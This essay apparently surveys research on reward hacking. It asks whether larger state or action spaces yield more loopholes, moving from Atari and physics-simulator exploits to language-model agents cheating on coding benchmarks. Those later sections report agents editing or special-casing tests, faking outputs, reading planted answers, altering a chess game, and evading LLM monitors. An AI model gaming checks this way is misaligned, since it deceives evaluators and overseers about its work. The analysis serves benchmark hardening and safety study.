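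Toromanoff and colleagues describe a loop in Bank Heist. Bonuses reappear when the player changes level, so the agent collected the same bonus repeatedly until time ran out. They found very similar behaviour in Elevator Action, Kangaroo, Krull and Tutankham. They call these policies sub-optimal, and a loop that earns less than proper play is not an exploit.

Whether the loops earn less than skilled play depends on how long a game can last. Toromanoff and colleagues allowed up to 100 hours. A loop that pays one point every ten seconds would earn 36,000 points in that time, while an honest player that earned a point every second but lost its last life after an hour would earn only 3,600. An agent that discounts the future heavily would still do better by playing honestly, because the points come ten times as fast. The respawning bonus is a plausible loophole in all five games, but the published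 description doesn't establish that it beats skilled play.

Bowling is a clearer case, caused by the training setup rather than the game itself. Many researchers clip Atari rewards to between −1 and 1. According to Toromanoff and colleagues, a perfect run of strikes brings a single reward of 300, which clipping reduces to 1. Knocking down pins one by one brings many small rewards that each count in full, so the agent learned to avoid strikes and spares.

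Clipping is a shared rule because one line of code applies it to every game. It changes nothing in Pong, where each rally is worth one point, and becomes a loophole only in games whose rewards differ greatly in size. Leaving rewards unclipped can also cause problems. Chrabaszcz and colleagues did not clip, and in Alien their agent took an item that made it invincible, then waited where enemies appear and killed them for large rewards. They note that their agents sometimes neglected a game's main objective to pursue such rewards.

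Sorted by what went wrong, the cases look like this:

| Game | Behaviour or fault | Reward loophole? |
|---|---|---|
| Q*bert | Lures an enemy off the edge and regains the lost life | Yes, if the aim is to clear levels |
| Q*bert | Triggers a bug worth nearly a million points | Yes |
| Bowling | Avoids strikes because of clipping | Yes |
| Bank Heist | Collects the same bonus repeatedly | Depends on game length and discounting |
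| Seaquest | Shoots until the oxygen runs out | No, better play earns more |
| Asterix | Score drops by a million when it reaches a million | No, the fault punishes good play |
| Pong | Wins by the maximum margin | No |

The Asterix fault comes from the emulator, which sends a reward of minus one million when the score counter overflows. Toromanoff and colleagues also found it in Video Pinball and Defender. They found that BattleZone, and less often Yar's Revenge, could freeze, after which 20 hours of random play neither earned a point nor ended the game. An agent rewarded for points gains nothing from a frozen game, though the freeze would be a loophole if the reward were for staying alive.

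They discovered the freezing by chance and think that other games probably have similar bugs. A blank entry in such a table is therefore weak evidence that a game has no loopholes. Even so, the documented loopholes come from particular features of the games: an enemy that follows the player off a ledge, a bonus that returns, a prize too big for the clipping rule. Counting pixels or joystick positions would not reveal any of these features.

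### Physics simulators

Each joint in a simulated robot adds to the dimension of the state and action spaces. But a hopping leg with three motors and a humanoid with seventeen can run in the same simulator, which calculates their movement with the same few formulas. Krakovna and colleagues describe a simulated robot that should have learned to walk but instead hooked its legs together and slid along the ground, which they class as exploiting a simulator bug. In 1994, Karl Sims warned in *Evolving Virtual Creatures* that evolving creatures would inevitably exploit any bug that leaked energy, and even rounding errors.

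Leaks of this kind arise because a simulator advances time in small steps. Take a weight on a frictionless spring that swings back and forth with angular frequency ω. The simplest method of calculation, Euler's method, holds the weight's speed and the force on it constant during each step of length h. The weight's energy should never change, but each step multiplies it by

1 + (ωh)².

With ω = 10 per second and steps of a hundredth of a second, the factor is 1.01. After one second, or 100 steps, the weight has 2.7 times its starting energy. An agent that earns reward for speed can learn to shake a springy limb and use the extra energy to move faster. Steps of a thousandth of a second would reduce the gain to about 10% per second. Updating the speed first, then using the new speed to update the position, stops the energy from growing indefinitely at either step length.

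Contact with the ground can also add energy. If a simulator checks for contact every hundredth of a second, a foot moving down at 5 metres per second can be 5 centimetres inside the floor before the simulator detects it. Many simulators then push it out as though the floor were a stiff spring, even though the foot met no resistance on the way in. With a stiffness of 10,000 newtons per metre, the push supplies 12.5 joules, enough to throw a 2-kilogram robot about 64 centimetres into the air.

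A single repair, to the time step or to the contact formula, removes either leak for every robot in the simulator. If loopholes are counted by the repairs they need, the hopping leg and the humanoid have the same ones. The humanoid has more limbs to shake and more pairs of parts that can collide, so it offers more exploits and perhaps makes them easier to find. Neither Krakovna's team nor Sims compared robots by number of joints, so the argument against joint count as a predictor is based on how the leaks work, not on a measured rate.

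### Lines of code and memory states

Software engineers have faced the same choice of measure for decades. Researchers who predict defects usually start with the length of the code rather than the number of states, because even a one-line program can have an enormous number of memory states.

One of the earliest formulas comes from Akiyama's *An Example of Software System Debugging* (1971), which used data from the Japanese company Fujitsu. It estimates the number of defects D in a module with L lines as

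D = 4.86 + 0.018L.

A module of 1,000 lines should have about 23 defects, and one of 10,000 lines about 185. Each extra line adds the same expected number of mistakes, much as each extra state-action pair does in the table model.

Later evidence is less clear. *Quantitative Analysis of Faults and Failures in a Complex Software System* (Fenton and Ohlsson, 2000) examined two releases of a large commercial system. A small number of modules contained most of the faults, but module size did not explain this concentration. The modules with the most faults in testing were also among those with the fewest after release. Likewise, an environment in which auditors have found many loopholes may be one of the safer ones if the auditors repaired them.

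Length predicts faults better when combined with other information. In *Predicting the Location and Number of Faults in Large Software Systems* (2005), Ostrand, Weyuker and Bell combined the length of each file with its history of changes and faults. On average, the 20% of files their model ranked as riskiest went on to contain 83% of the faults. Such a ranking helps someone decide what to inspect first, and the result suggests that an auditor should record how often the designer has revised a reward, as well as how long its code is.

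The length of the code that defines an environment's rules and reward is therefore a better candidate for predicting loopholes than |S| or |A|, though a rough one. Code length can also miss mistakes in the reward's design, as ordinary software studies can. In Boat Race, the code that awards 3 points for each arrow tile can run exactly as written, so a search for coding errors would find none. The mistake was the decision to award those points without deducting any for going back.

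## Experiments that change size, and experiments that change the rules at fixed size

The faults people happen to find in existing games and programs can't show what would have happened if the same environment had been larger. To learn that, a researcher has to change either the size or the rules while holding the other fixed. Several experiments come close to this, but none counts loopholes. They measure how much true return an agent loses by training on a proxy, or how easily it learns a known exploit, so they are evidence about discovery and harm more than about the number of loopholes.

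### Nine proxies in four environments

In their 2022 study, Pan and colleagues wrote nine flawed proxy rewards for four environments. In a traffic simulation, the agent sets the acceleration of a few self-driving cars among simulated human drivers. In a COVID simulation, it raises, lowers or maintains the level of social distancing rules. In the Atari game Riverraid, it flies a plane over a river, and in a glucose simulation, it gives insulin to a patient with diabetes. The main experiment kept each environment and proxy fixed and varied the size of the agent's neural network by a factor of between 100 and 10,000. The true reward fell for five of the nine proxies:

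| Environment | What the agent observes | Actions | Proxies tried | Proxies that lowered true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | Positions and speeds of nearby cars | Continuous | 4 | 3 |
| COVID | Test results | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Riverraid | Screen pixels | 18 | 2 | 0 |
| Glucose | Four hours of glucose levels and insulin doses | Continuous | 1 | 1 |

The size of the observation space does not predict these results. The Riverraid agent observes thousands of pixels, while the glucose agent observes 96 numbers (a glucose level and a dose every five minutes for four hours). Yet the only glucose proxy lowered the true reward, and neither Riverraid proxy did.

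Action-space size looks like a more promising predictor. Four of the five proxies with continuous actions lowered the true reward, compared with one of the four with discrete actions. But if the five failures were distributed at random among the nine proxies, there would be a one in six chance that at least four would be in the continuous group. The researchers also wrote the proxies themselves, so the proportions partly reflect which mistakes they chose to try.

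The two COVID proxies were tested with the same simulated population and the same three actions, so size cannot explain why only one of them failed. The true reward balances economic, health and political costs. A proxy that gave too little weight to health did not lower the true reward, but one that ignored political costs did. Under the second proxy, agents with larger networks tightened restrictions early, before the public could see signs of an outbreak. This kept both hospital use and restrictions low on average, but at a high political cost.

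Riverraid had loopholes despite its zero in the table. One of its proxies rewarded the plane for staying alive while shooting as little as possible, and the true reward was the game score. Most agents that survived longer also scored more, because they passed more checkpoints. But some agents earned a high proxy reward by exploiting a simulator bug that halts the plane at the start of the level while the game keeps running. The other Riverraid proxy gave too little weight to smooth flying. Enlarging the network did not lower the true reward for this proxy, but training for longer did, after an initial period in which both rewards rose. Whether a proxy appears in the last column of the table therefore depends on how the researchers strengthened the agent.

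Comparing hacking rates between whole suites of environments has similar problems. Someone might compare the share of episodes with suspicious behaviour in Atari games, which have up to 18 actions, and in MuJoCo, a physics simulator whose robots have continuous controls. The two suites also differ in subject, rewards and the algorithms people usually train on them, and the labeller may recognise cheating more easily in one suite. Even perfect labels would not give the number of loopholes. If one loophole appears in 30 of 100 episodes, the rate is 30%, while ten loopholes that appear in two episodes each give at most 20%.

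### Finer control of the same cars

Pan and colleagues also changed the size of an action space directly. In the traffic simulation, they rounded each acceleration to the nearest multiple of a chosen step, keeping the rewards and the size of the network the same. As the step got smaller, the proxy reward stayed roughly level and the true reward fell.

For an agent that controls four cars with accelerations from −3 to 3 metres per second squared, reducing the step between allowed accelerations from 1 to 0.1 would raise the number of actions from 7⁴ = 2,401 to 61⁴ = 13,845,841.

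This experiment is good evidence that a larger action space can make the outcome worse while the proxy stays the same, but it does not show that the larger action space contained more loopholes. Every multiple of 1 is also a multiple of 0.1, so the finer action space includes all the coarse actions, and the best possible proxy return cannot fall. In practice, the agents moved to policies with about the same proxy return and a lower true return, much as the boat in Boat Race can replace laps with oscillations without losing points. A single defect in the reward, present at every step size, would be enough to produce this. The returns alone are not enough to determine whether fine control made a new exploit possible or made an old one easier to learn.

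A similar effect appeared without any change in the action space. In the COVID simulation, the researchers increased the rate of random testing, which gave the agent a more accurate picture of the outbreak. The proxy reward stayed about the same and the true reward fell slightly. Finer actions and better information both make an agent more capable, which supports Pan and colleagues' reading of these experiments as measures of the agent's power.

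The later traffic experiment in *Correlated Proxies* did not test rounding, so the evidence for an effect of action-space size still comes from one curve in one simulation.

The relationship between the proxy and true rewards was more informative than either kind of size. Pan and colleagues measured the correlation between the two rewards over 30 runs of each trained agent. Reward pairs with a very high correlation showed no hacking, and the pair with a negative correlation showed the most. Many pairs in between had clearly positive correlations but still led to hacking. The correlation also depends on which agent produced the runs, and was lower late in training than at the start, so a better measure would depend only on the environment and the two rewards.

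### The angle between two rewards

*Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Bai and colleagues, 2023) uses such a measure. It is based on the visit counts that Skalse and colleagues used to prove their theorem about hackable rewards. A policy's occupancy measure is the full list of its visit counts, one for each combination of state and action.

An occupancy measure contains |S| × |A| numbers, but they cannot all vary freely. An agent can leave a state only as often as it starts there or arrives there, after allowing for the discount. This gives one equation per state and leaves

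|S||A| − |S| = |S|(|A| − 1)

independent numbers. For the six-state cleaning robot, that is 6 × 2 = 12. The occupancy measures of all possible policies fill a polytope, a flat-sided shape like a polygon but usually with more dimensions. Its corners are deterministic policies, and the points between them are policies that randomise. The numbers of states and actions set the dimension of this space, the transitions determine the polytope's shape, and each reward is a direction across it.

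Two rewards can differ without changing how policies rank. For example, the potential shaping described by Ng and colleagues adds the same amount to every policy's return. Karwowski and colleagues remove any such shaping from both rewards and measure the angle between what is left. At 0°, the two rewards rank all policies identically, and at 180° they rank them in opposite orders.

A simplified version of the cleaning robot shows how the angle can make training go wrong. Suppose the robot chooses once among three actions. Shutting its camera earns 10 proxy points and 0 true points, cleaning the floor earns 9 of each, and leaving the mess in plain view earns 0 of each. With one state and three actions, the polytope has 1 × (3 − 1) = 2 dimensions and is a triangle whose corners are the three actions. Subtracting each reward's average from its values leaves (3.67, 2.67, −6.33) for the proxy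 and (−3, 6, −3) for the true reward, and the angle between these vectors is about 65°.

The robot starts by choosing each course a third of the time, then always moves in the direction that raises its proxy return fastest:

| Point on the path | Shuts camera | Cleans | Leaves mess | Proxy return | True return |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Centre of the triangle | 33% | 33% | 33% | 6.33 | 3.00 |
| Edge of the triangle | 53% | 47% | 0% | 9.53 | 4.26 |
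| Corner of the triangle | 100% | 0% | 0% | 10.00 | 0.00 |

At first, the proxy and true returns both rise because the robot leaves the mess less often. Once it reaches the edge, it never leaves the mess, so it can raise its proxy return further only by cleaning less and shutting its camera more. It loses all of its true return while gaining the last half point of proxy return.

Now suppose that shutting the camera earns no proxy points. The proxy and true rewards become identical, so the angle falls from 65° to 0°, and the same training method leads to the corner where the robot always cleans. The number of states and actions stays the same, and so does the triangle.

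This geometry explains why a larger angle makes a fall in true return more likely. Each time training reaches a boundary, it has to turn, and the new direction may lead away from the true reward. A smaller angle leaves more room to turn safely. More states and actions add dimensions and usually boundaries, but the number of dimensions does not determine where the boundaries lie or how the two rewards point relative to them. Karwowski and colleagues give an example with only two states and two actions in which training on a proxy first raises the true return and then lowers it.

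They also use the angle to decide when to stop training. If the angle is at most θ, training should stop once the proxy return gained per unit of distance through the polytope falls below sin θ times the length of the proxy reward, measured after removing the part that does not affect rankings. In the triangle, that length is 7.79 and the threshold is 7.07. The gain per unit of distance is 7.79 on the way to the edge and 0.71 along it, so the rule stops the robot at the edge, with a true return of 4.26. In their experiments, the rule prevented every fall in true return, but it gave up between 10% and 44% of the reward on average, depending on the type of environment. Using the rule requires an upper bound on the angle, which the number of states or actions does not provide.

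### Random environments with up to 512 states

Karwowski and colleagues measured how often training on a proxy raises the true return and later lowers it. They used square grids from 2 × 2 to 14 × 14 with five actions, smaller grids with a cliff, branching trees, and random environments with 2 to 512 states and 2 to 4 actions. For each environment, they drew two rewards at random, treated one as the true reward, and blended the two in different proportions to make ten proxies. True return rose and then fell in 19.3% of the 30,400 cases.

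The 19.3% is not a rate for environments in general, since it depends on how the researchers generated the environments and rewards. It also can't show the effect of size, because several properties changed together. Karwowski and colleagues recognised this and ran a second set of experiments on random environments. They started from a standard mix, with 8 to 64 states and 2 to 16 actions, and altered the range of one property at a time. They then correlated that property with the size of the drop in true return, after rescaling returns so that the worst policy scored 0 and the best scored 1:

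| Property | Correlation with the drop |
|---|---|
| Number of states | −0.01 |
| Number of actions | −0.06 |
| Discount factor | 0.07 |
| Sparsity of the rewards | −0.09 |
| Angle between proxy and true reward | 0.29 |

The number of states had no detectable effect, and a repeat with larger environments gave the same correlation. The estimate is fairly precise in absolute terms. Moving from 8 states to 64 lowers the fitted drop by about 0.003 on the scale from 0 to 1, with a 95% confidence interval from a fall of 0.010 to a rise of 0.004. But the average drop was only about 0.028 for 8 states, so the experiment doesn't rule out a moderate relative effect.

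Environments with more actions had slightly smaller drops, the opposite of what the argument from a larger search space predicts. Karwowski and colleagues call the effect surprisingly significant, but a correlation of −0.06 accounts for less than half of one percent of the variation, compared with about 8% for the angle. The significance test also probably overstates how certain the effect is, because it appears to treat the ten proxies for each environment as independent, although they share the same transitions and the same pair of rewards.

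In these environments, the researchers drew the reward for each state separately, so the number of states where the proxy and true rewards disagree grows roughly in proportion to the total number of states. This resembles the model in which a designer enters every outcome by hand, but with nearly all the entries wrong. The drop in true return does not grow with the number of wrong entries. That number would therefore have been a poor predictor of harm, even in the kind of environment where it depends most directly on size.

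This result may not apply to designed environments, for two reasons. First, environments with random transitions have no rooms, corridors or tools. Each action scatters the agent across the whole state space, which leaves little opportunity for an exploit that needs several deliberate steps. Second, a random proxy has many small, unrelated errors, while a designer who forgets about the camera shutter creates one large, structured error. The study is good evidence against a universal effect of state count on the size of the drop, but a correlation could still exist among environments that people build.

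### A larger grid and a harder trick

*MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) provides a more structured test by varying the size of an environment with a known loophole. In its Camera Dropbox environment, an agent on a 4 × 4 grid should push one box into a hole, and the run ends when a camera sees a box go in. The agent earns 1 point for every box and loses 0.01 points per step. It can therefore earn more by blocking the camera with one box, which lets it put both boxes in the hole. The true reward gives 1 point for the first box and subtracts 1 point for each further box.

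Suppose honest play takes 8 steps and the trick takes 25. Honest play earns 1 − 0.08 = 0.92 points under both rewards. The trick earns 2 − 0.25 = 1.75 proxy points and 1 − 1 − 0.25 = −0.25 true points. A run lasts at most 50 steps, so the extra steps can never subtract more than half a point, but the second box adds a full proxy point. An agent that plans far enough ahead will always choose the trick if it has time to finish.

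Farquhar and colleagues varied how far ahead the agent planned. At a horizon of one step, it considered only the immediate reward plus an overseer's estimate of how useful the action would be later. The overseer's estimate came from a policy that solved the task as intended, sometimes with random noise added. With a one-step horizon and an accurate estimate, the agent learned to push in one box and stop, whereas at longer horizons it learned to block the camera.

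The researchers then enlarged the grid. Both the honest route and the trick became longer, so the agent needed to plan further ahead to learn either one, but the pattern stayed the same. If the agent and two identical boxes can occupy any three different cells, a 4 × 4 grid has 1,680 arrangements and a 6 × 6 grid has 21,420, so the state space is almost thirteen times as large. The loophole in both grids is that a blocked camera does not end the run. Ending the run whenever any box falls in, even if the camera is blocked, fixes every grid.

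In this case, a larger grid keeps weak planners from exploiting the defect but doesn't remove it. If the grid were so large that the trick took more than the 50 steps allowed, no agent could complete it, and an auditor who only watched agents would find nothing. Extending the time limit would bring the exploit back. An auditor searching for loopholes therefore has to look more steps ahead on a large grid than on a small one to get equally good evidence that there are none.

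Another experiment changed a rule instead of the grid. The environment now had four partly transparent boxes, and the agent needed one, two or three of them to block the camera, depending on the version. Every version had the same possible arrangements of the agent and boxes. When the trick required more boxes, the agent could plan further ahead without learning it. Changing the rule at fixed size thus had the same kind of effect on discovery as changing the size. An auditor who knew only the number of states could not tell which version made the trick easier to discover.

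Both experiments study one loophole that the researchers built into one small world. They are useful because the loophole is known in advance, so any change in how often agents use it must come from how hard it is to learn or how much reward it gives.

### The same game with more randomness

Changing the rules can also affect whether a loophole exists. In *World Models*, Ha and Schmidhuber (2018) trained a neural network to simulate a level of the video game Doom in which the player dodges fireballs. They then trained an agent entirely inside the simulation and tested it in the real game. The score in both was the number of time steps the agent survived, up to 2,100. Survival in the simulation was the proxy reward, and survival in the real game was the true reward.

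A single number, the temperature, controlled how random the simulation was. The format of the observations and the available actions stayed the same at every setting. The average scores were:

| Temperature | Score in the simulation | Score in the real game |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 2,086 | 193 |
| 0.50 | 2,060 | 196 |
| 1.00 | 1,145 | 868 |
| 1.15 | 918 | 1,092 |
| 1.30 | 732 | 753 |

An agent that moved at random in the real game survived for 210 steps on average. The agents trained at the two lowest temperatures did slightly worse, despite nearly perfect scores in the simulation. At a temperature of 0.10, a defect in the simulation's transitions meant that the monsters failed to shoot fireballs, so an agent could do almost anything and earn the maximum reward without learning to dodge.

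Nominal size is the same in all five settings, so it cannot explain why the gap between simulated and real scores shrank from 1,893 steps to almost nothing. The variety of situations that actually occur probably explains some of the change, but in the opposite direction from the usual prediction. A simulation with little randomness produces fewer different situations, and it was the least reliable to train in.

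Adding randomness improved the agent only up to a point. At a randomness setting of 1.30, the simulated and real scores nearly agree, but the agent survives about 340 fewer steps in the real game than at 1.15. The extra randomness made the simulation harder to exploit, but also harder to learn from.

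## Language-model agents with the same commands and different loophole rates

Language models that work as software agents usually act by typing commands into a shell, the text interface to a computer. The set of possible commands is enormous, but it is nearly the same whether the task is to repair a database or train a classifier. The size of this nominal action space therefore cannot explain why agents can exploit some tasks and not others.

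Exploit rates differ widely even among agents with the same commands. In June 2025 METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, found that OpenAI's o3 cheated in 30.4% of its runs on RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks (reported in Zhong, Segal and colleagues, 2026, *Hardening Agent Benchmarks with Adversarial Hacker-Fixer Loops*). Roth, Bercovich and Efroni ran four newer models on three coding benchmarks (2026, *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench*). The models cheated on 78% to 100% of tasks in one benchmark, where no honest solution could pass the tests, and on at most 2% in another, EvilGenie. On the researchers' own benchmark, which leaves a folder of answers within reach, they cheated on 23% to 45% of tasks when the prompt gave no warning. The order of the models also changed, with GLM-5.2 cheating most often when answers lay within reach and least often on the impossible tasks.

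These rates depend on the agent as well as the environment. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner, 2026) compared four pairs of models in the same eight settings. In each pair, the model that had received extra reinforcement learning to improve its reasoning exploited the settings 32% to 170% more often. Some of the increase came from greater competence, since the models without the extra training sometimes could not get far enough into a complicated task to cheat. Learning about the environments themselves requires deliberately searching them for loopholes.

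### A search of 1,860 terminal tasks

In *Terminal Wrench*, Bercovich, Segal and colleagues (2026) ran such a search on 1,860 tasks from five public benchmarks for agents that use a shell. Each task has its own grader, a set of automated tests.

In the first stage, the researchers added an instruction to each prompt to look for ways to pass the tests without solving the task as intended. They ran over 40,000 trials, more than 20 per task on average, and a language model classified each trial as an exploit, an honest solution or a failure. In 395 tasks, at least one trial was an exploit.

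Across so many trials, even a judge that mislabelled one in a thousand would get about 40 wrong. The second stage therefore attacks only the 395 candidates again, more thoroughly and with more trials for each. After automatic classification and spot checks by hand, the researchers confirmed 331 tasks as hackable, which is 84% of the candidates and 17.8% of all the tasks. The true share is probably higher, because an exploit that works in only 5% of attempts would fail in all 21 attempts about a third of the time.

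Zhong and colleagues, whose team overlaps with Bercovich's, later gave a figure of 323 hackable tasks out of 1,968, or 16%. The larger total counts 108 tasks twice because they appear in two benchmarks, so the share of distinct tasks is 17.4%. Both papers report the same 3,632 exploit runs, so the drop from 331 to 323 looks like a correction to the list of tasks rather than the result of a new search. The original counts for each benchmark were:

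| Benchmark | Tasks | Hackable tasks | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenThoughts-TB-dev | 70 | 9 | 12.9% |
| Terminal-Bench (original) | 233 | 36 | 15.5% |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 | 89 | 14 | 15.7% |
| SETA | 1,376 | 241 | 17.5% |
| Terminal-Bench Pro | 200 | 48 | 24.0% |

Some of this spread is probably due to chance, since several of the benchmarks are small. Within each benchmark, agents could type the same commands in the hackable tasks as in the other tasks, so the nominal number of actions does not distinguish them. The tasks do differ in which files and programs are present, and neither paper reports their effective sizes, so loopholes could still be linked to effective size.

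The exploits suggest that the tests were weak. In 62% of the exploit runs, the agent handed in work that passed every test but did nothing useful, and in 29% it made up the expected output. Only 12% involved replacing or altering the computer's own programs. Some runs may fall into more than one class. Many of these exploits would probably have worked for an agent that could only submit a file.

The 331 figure is the number of tasks with at least one loophole, and some tasks have several. In one SETA task, the agent must set up a virtual display with three resolutions. Agents found three ways to pass without doing so, by faking the installed software, the running process, or the program that reports the result. Checking for one of these fakes leaves the other two open. If loopholes are counted by the number of repairs needed, this task therefore has three, or one if a single test of whether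 the display works would stop all three.

### Flaws that cover a whole benchmark

Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?*, built BenchJack, an automated auditor that reads a benchmark's code, looks for flaws in the grading and tries to build a working exploit. They ran it on ten popular benchmarks with between 17 and 5,030 tasks each. In nine of them, BenchJack's exploit earned credit on almost every task without solving any. The exception was AgentBench, which mixes several different kinds of task, and where the exploit worked on all the database tasks.

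One of the nine was Terminal-Bench, with 89 tasks. Bercovich's team found only 14 hackable tasks in what appears to be the same set. The agents could type the same commands in both studies, but the searches were different. Bercovich's agents saw only the task description and mostly found faults in the tests for individual tasks. BenchJack read the grading code and found that the agent and the grader were not properly separated, which affected every task. A low share of hackable tasks can therefore result simply from a weak search.

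Poor separation of this kind is one of the eight classes of flaw that Wang and colleagues describe. It made many of the benchmark-wide exploits possible, as did misplaced trust, where the grader accepts a result that the agent could have written itself. Other classes include answers stored where the agent can read them, graders that run the agent's text as code, and checks that look only for certain words.

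BenchJack reported 219 flaws, most of which affected either one task or every task in a benchmark. A flaw in a shared grader works like a faulty shared rule in a large environment. Suppose a benchmark has 500 tasks, one flaw that affects all of them and 20 flaws that each affect a different task. Fixing the shared flaw leaves 20 tasks (4%) hackable, whereas fixing only the other 20 flaws leaves all 500 hackable.

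KernelBench, which asks models to write fast programs for graphics processors, is a real example. Its 100 basic tasks share one grader, and an agent could interfere with how that grader measured speed. Zhong and colleagues hardened the grader with what they call a hacker-fixer loop. In each round, one agent attacks the grader, a second repairs whatever the first exploited, and the repair stands only if an honest solution still passes. A shared store made repairs found on one task available to the others. Every line in the final grader for the first task came from work on 13 other tasks.

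The loop reduced the success rate of new attacks on KernelBench by Gemini 3.1 Pro from 76% to 0%, and by Claude Opus 4.7 from 61% to 0%. On 77 Terminal-Bench tasks, where much of the test code is specific to one task, Gemini's success rate fell only from 39% to 17%. The agents' commands stayed almost the same throughout. (At one point a repair also blocked a legitimate way of building programs, because the only honest solution used to check the repairs did not need it.)

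After Wang's team patched the ten benchmarks once, nearly all the old exploits failed, but BenchJack found new ones. The share of hackable tasks fell by more than half in only four benchmarks, which had separated the agent from the grader better from the start. Three rounds of repair brought that share below 10% in all four, and BenchJack found no hackable tasks left in two of them, WebArena and OSWorld. OSWorld gives an agent control of a whole desktop computer, so a wide choice of actions did not prevent the repairs from working there.

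### Who can see or edit the tests

In *ImpossibleBench*, Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025) created coding tasks that no honest solution can pass. They altered the tests in existing tasks to contradict the written instructions, for example by requiring 3 where the right answer is 2. They told agents to follow the instructions and leave the tests alone, so an agent that passes has almost certainly cheated. One set of 349 tasks comes from SWE-bench, a benchmark of repairs to real software projects. GPT-5 cheated on 76% of these when the researchers had changed a single expected answer in each task.

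An agent in this setup can exploit two defects, a wrong test and an editable test file. The researchers fixed the second by restoring the original tests before scoring, which in effect made them read-only. An agent could still type the same commands, but its edits no longer counted. This was especially effective against Claude Opus 4.1, which had cheated mainly by editing tests. It did not stop other methods, such as writing a program that recognises a particular test and returns the expected answer.

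Hiding the tests reduced cheating to nearly zero. The loophole remained, because the incorrect test would still have rewarded a wrong answer, but the agents could not see which wrong answer would pass. Hiding the tests also made agents worse at the original, solvable tasks.

*ImpossibleBench* also contains a comparison that seems to favour size. A second set of tasks comes from LiveCodeBench, where each problem needs only one function. GPT-5 cheated far less on these than on the SWE-bench tasks, which involve whole projects with many files. But the result depended on the prompt. The strict prompt told the model to stop and report any faulty test, and the looser one told it only to implement what the task described without modifying the tests. In the version where two tests contradict each other, GPT-5's cheating rates were:

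| Prompt | Single-function tasks | Whole-project tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Strict | 1% | 54% |
| Looser | Over 85% | 66% |

With the strict prompt, the larger environments had far more cheating. With the looser prompt, the smaller ones had more. Neither set of environments had changed, and neither had its loopholes. (The agents also had more tools and more turns on the whole projects, so even a consistent difference would have been hard to attribute to size.)

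Size did affect how often cheating went unnoticed. Language models that monitored the agents caught 86% to 89% of cheating on the single-function tasks but only 42% to 65% on the whole projects. In some missed cases, the agent had given a plausible excuse, such as the need to keep older software working. Anyone who counts exploits with such a monitor will tend to undercount them in large projects.

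### What the tools can reach

The best argument for counting actions is that new tools can create loopholes. If a chess program accepts only legal moves, a model can win only by playing chess. In *Demonstrating specification gaming in reasoning models* (2025), Bondarenko, Volk and colleagues also gave the model a shell. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* reports that the agent in this experiment had access to the game's full code. With a shell and the code, a model may be able to win by altering the game.

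A shell adds a vast number of actions, but the loophole comes from what those actions can affect. If the shell ran on a separate computer with no connection to the game, the model could type just as many commands, but none would affect the result. Even if the model had no shell, one extra button that removed the opponent's queen would create an obvious loophole while adding only a single action.

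*Hack-Verifiable Environments* comes close to testing this directly, because it adds much the same file commands to many text games and varies what the files contain. In eight two-player games, one file revealed the opponent's private instructions and another let the agent insert text into what the opponent saw. With the same games and commands, agents read the instructions in 17.5% of runs and inserted text in 3.8%, averaged over twelve models. In single-player games, agents opened a planted solution in 12.7% of runs and exploited a planted bug in 34.8%, although these averages cover different sets of games.

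Wang and colleagues take a similar view of permissions. They note that internet access may give an agent nothing to exploit if there is nothing useful online, and that excessive permissions rarely break a benchmark on their own. Permissions matter when they let an agent exploit another flaw. For example, the model IQuest-Coder-V1 copied about a quarter of its correct answers on SWE-bench from the projects' version history. Reading that history is a normal part of programming, and the flaw was that it contained the answers.

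Extra tools can also increase cheating even when they don't let agents do anything new. In the simpler setup for the impossible SWE-bench tasks, agents had a shell, which can already run programs and edit files. The fuller setup added separate tools for running Python, editing text and writing down thoughts, and both honest performance and cheating rose. Zhong and colleagues suspect that models are more inclined to cheat with such tools because they were mostly trained with them.

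Giving the agents one more option led to much less cheating in two of the three models. When agents could stop and ask for human help with a faulty task, GPT-5's cheating rate fell from 54% to 9% and o3's from 49% to 12%. Claude Opus 4.1's rate changed much less.

A model can have a high exploit rate even when it has very few actions to choose from. In one of the eight settings by Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues, a model answers a multiple-choice question after learning that the grader will give the most points for a particular wrong answer. This setting had one of the three highest average exploit rates, along with an easy programming task and a simulated sales job in which the model could reach its quota only by recording invalid sales.

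The number of tools is still a rough warning, because nearly every tool lets the agent read or change something. A more direct measure is the overlap between what the agent can reach and what the grader relies on. For a terminal task, an auditor can list the files, programs and settings the grader uses, then mark those the agent can read or change. Even a hundred new commands add no loophole of this kind if they leave this list unchanged, though they may make an existing one easier to use. The list would not reveal a test that accepts useless work, which was the most common problem in Terminal Wrench.

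### Harder tasks and longer tasks

Size could also be related to exploit rates because larger environments often contain harder tasks. In the three puzzles from *Hack-Verifiable Environments*, hacking mostly rose with difficulty. Roth and colleagues planted the same kind of folder, containing the solution and the tests, in each of 89 terminal tasks. They grouped the tasks by how long models took to solve them honestly, and found that agents opened the planted files more often on the harder tasks.

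The planted loophole was the same throughout, so the difference must come from how agents behaved. Longer tasks might give agents more time to stumble on the folder, but this is unlikely to explain the whole difference, because half of the first hacks came in the first quarter of a run.

*ImpossibleBench* found the reverse, with models cheating more often on the impossible versions of easier SWE-bench tasks. The two results are compatible if agents respond to both the effort of honest work and the effort of cheating. In the planted-folder tasks, honest work became harder while the answers stayed about equally easy to open. In the impossible tasks, honest work could never succeed, so difficulty affected only the effort of cheating. Zhong's team suggest that agents may need more time to understand a difficult project even to find a shortcut through it.

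*Hack-Verifiable Environments* also directly varied how hard it was to cheat. In the word game Wordle, the researchers hid the answer file in six ways, ranging from giving its location in the prompt to encrypting it and placing it among many decoy folders and files. Hack rates fell as the answer became harder to find, and two of the five models cheated every time at the easiest level and never at any other. Decoy folders make the environment larger, and here they were associated with less cheating. Making the honest task harder, which can also come with a larger environment, increases cheating. A study that records only size would not separate these two effects.

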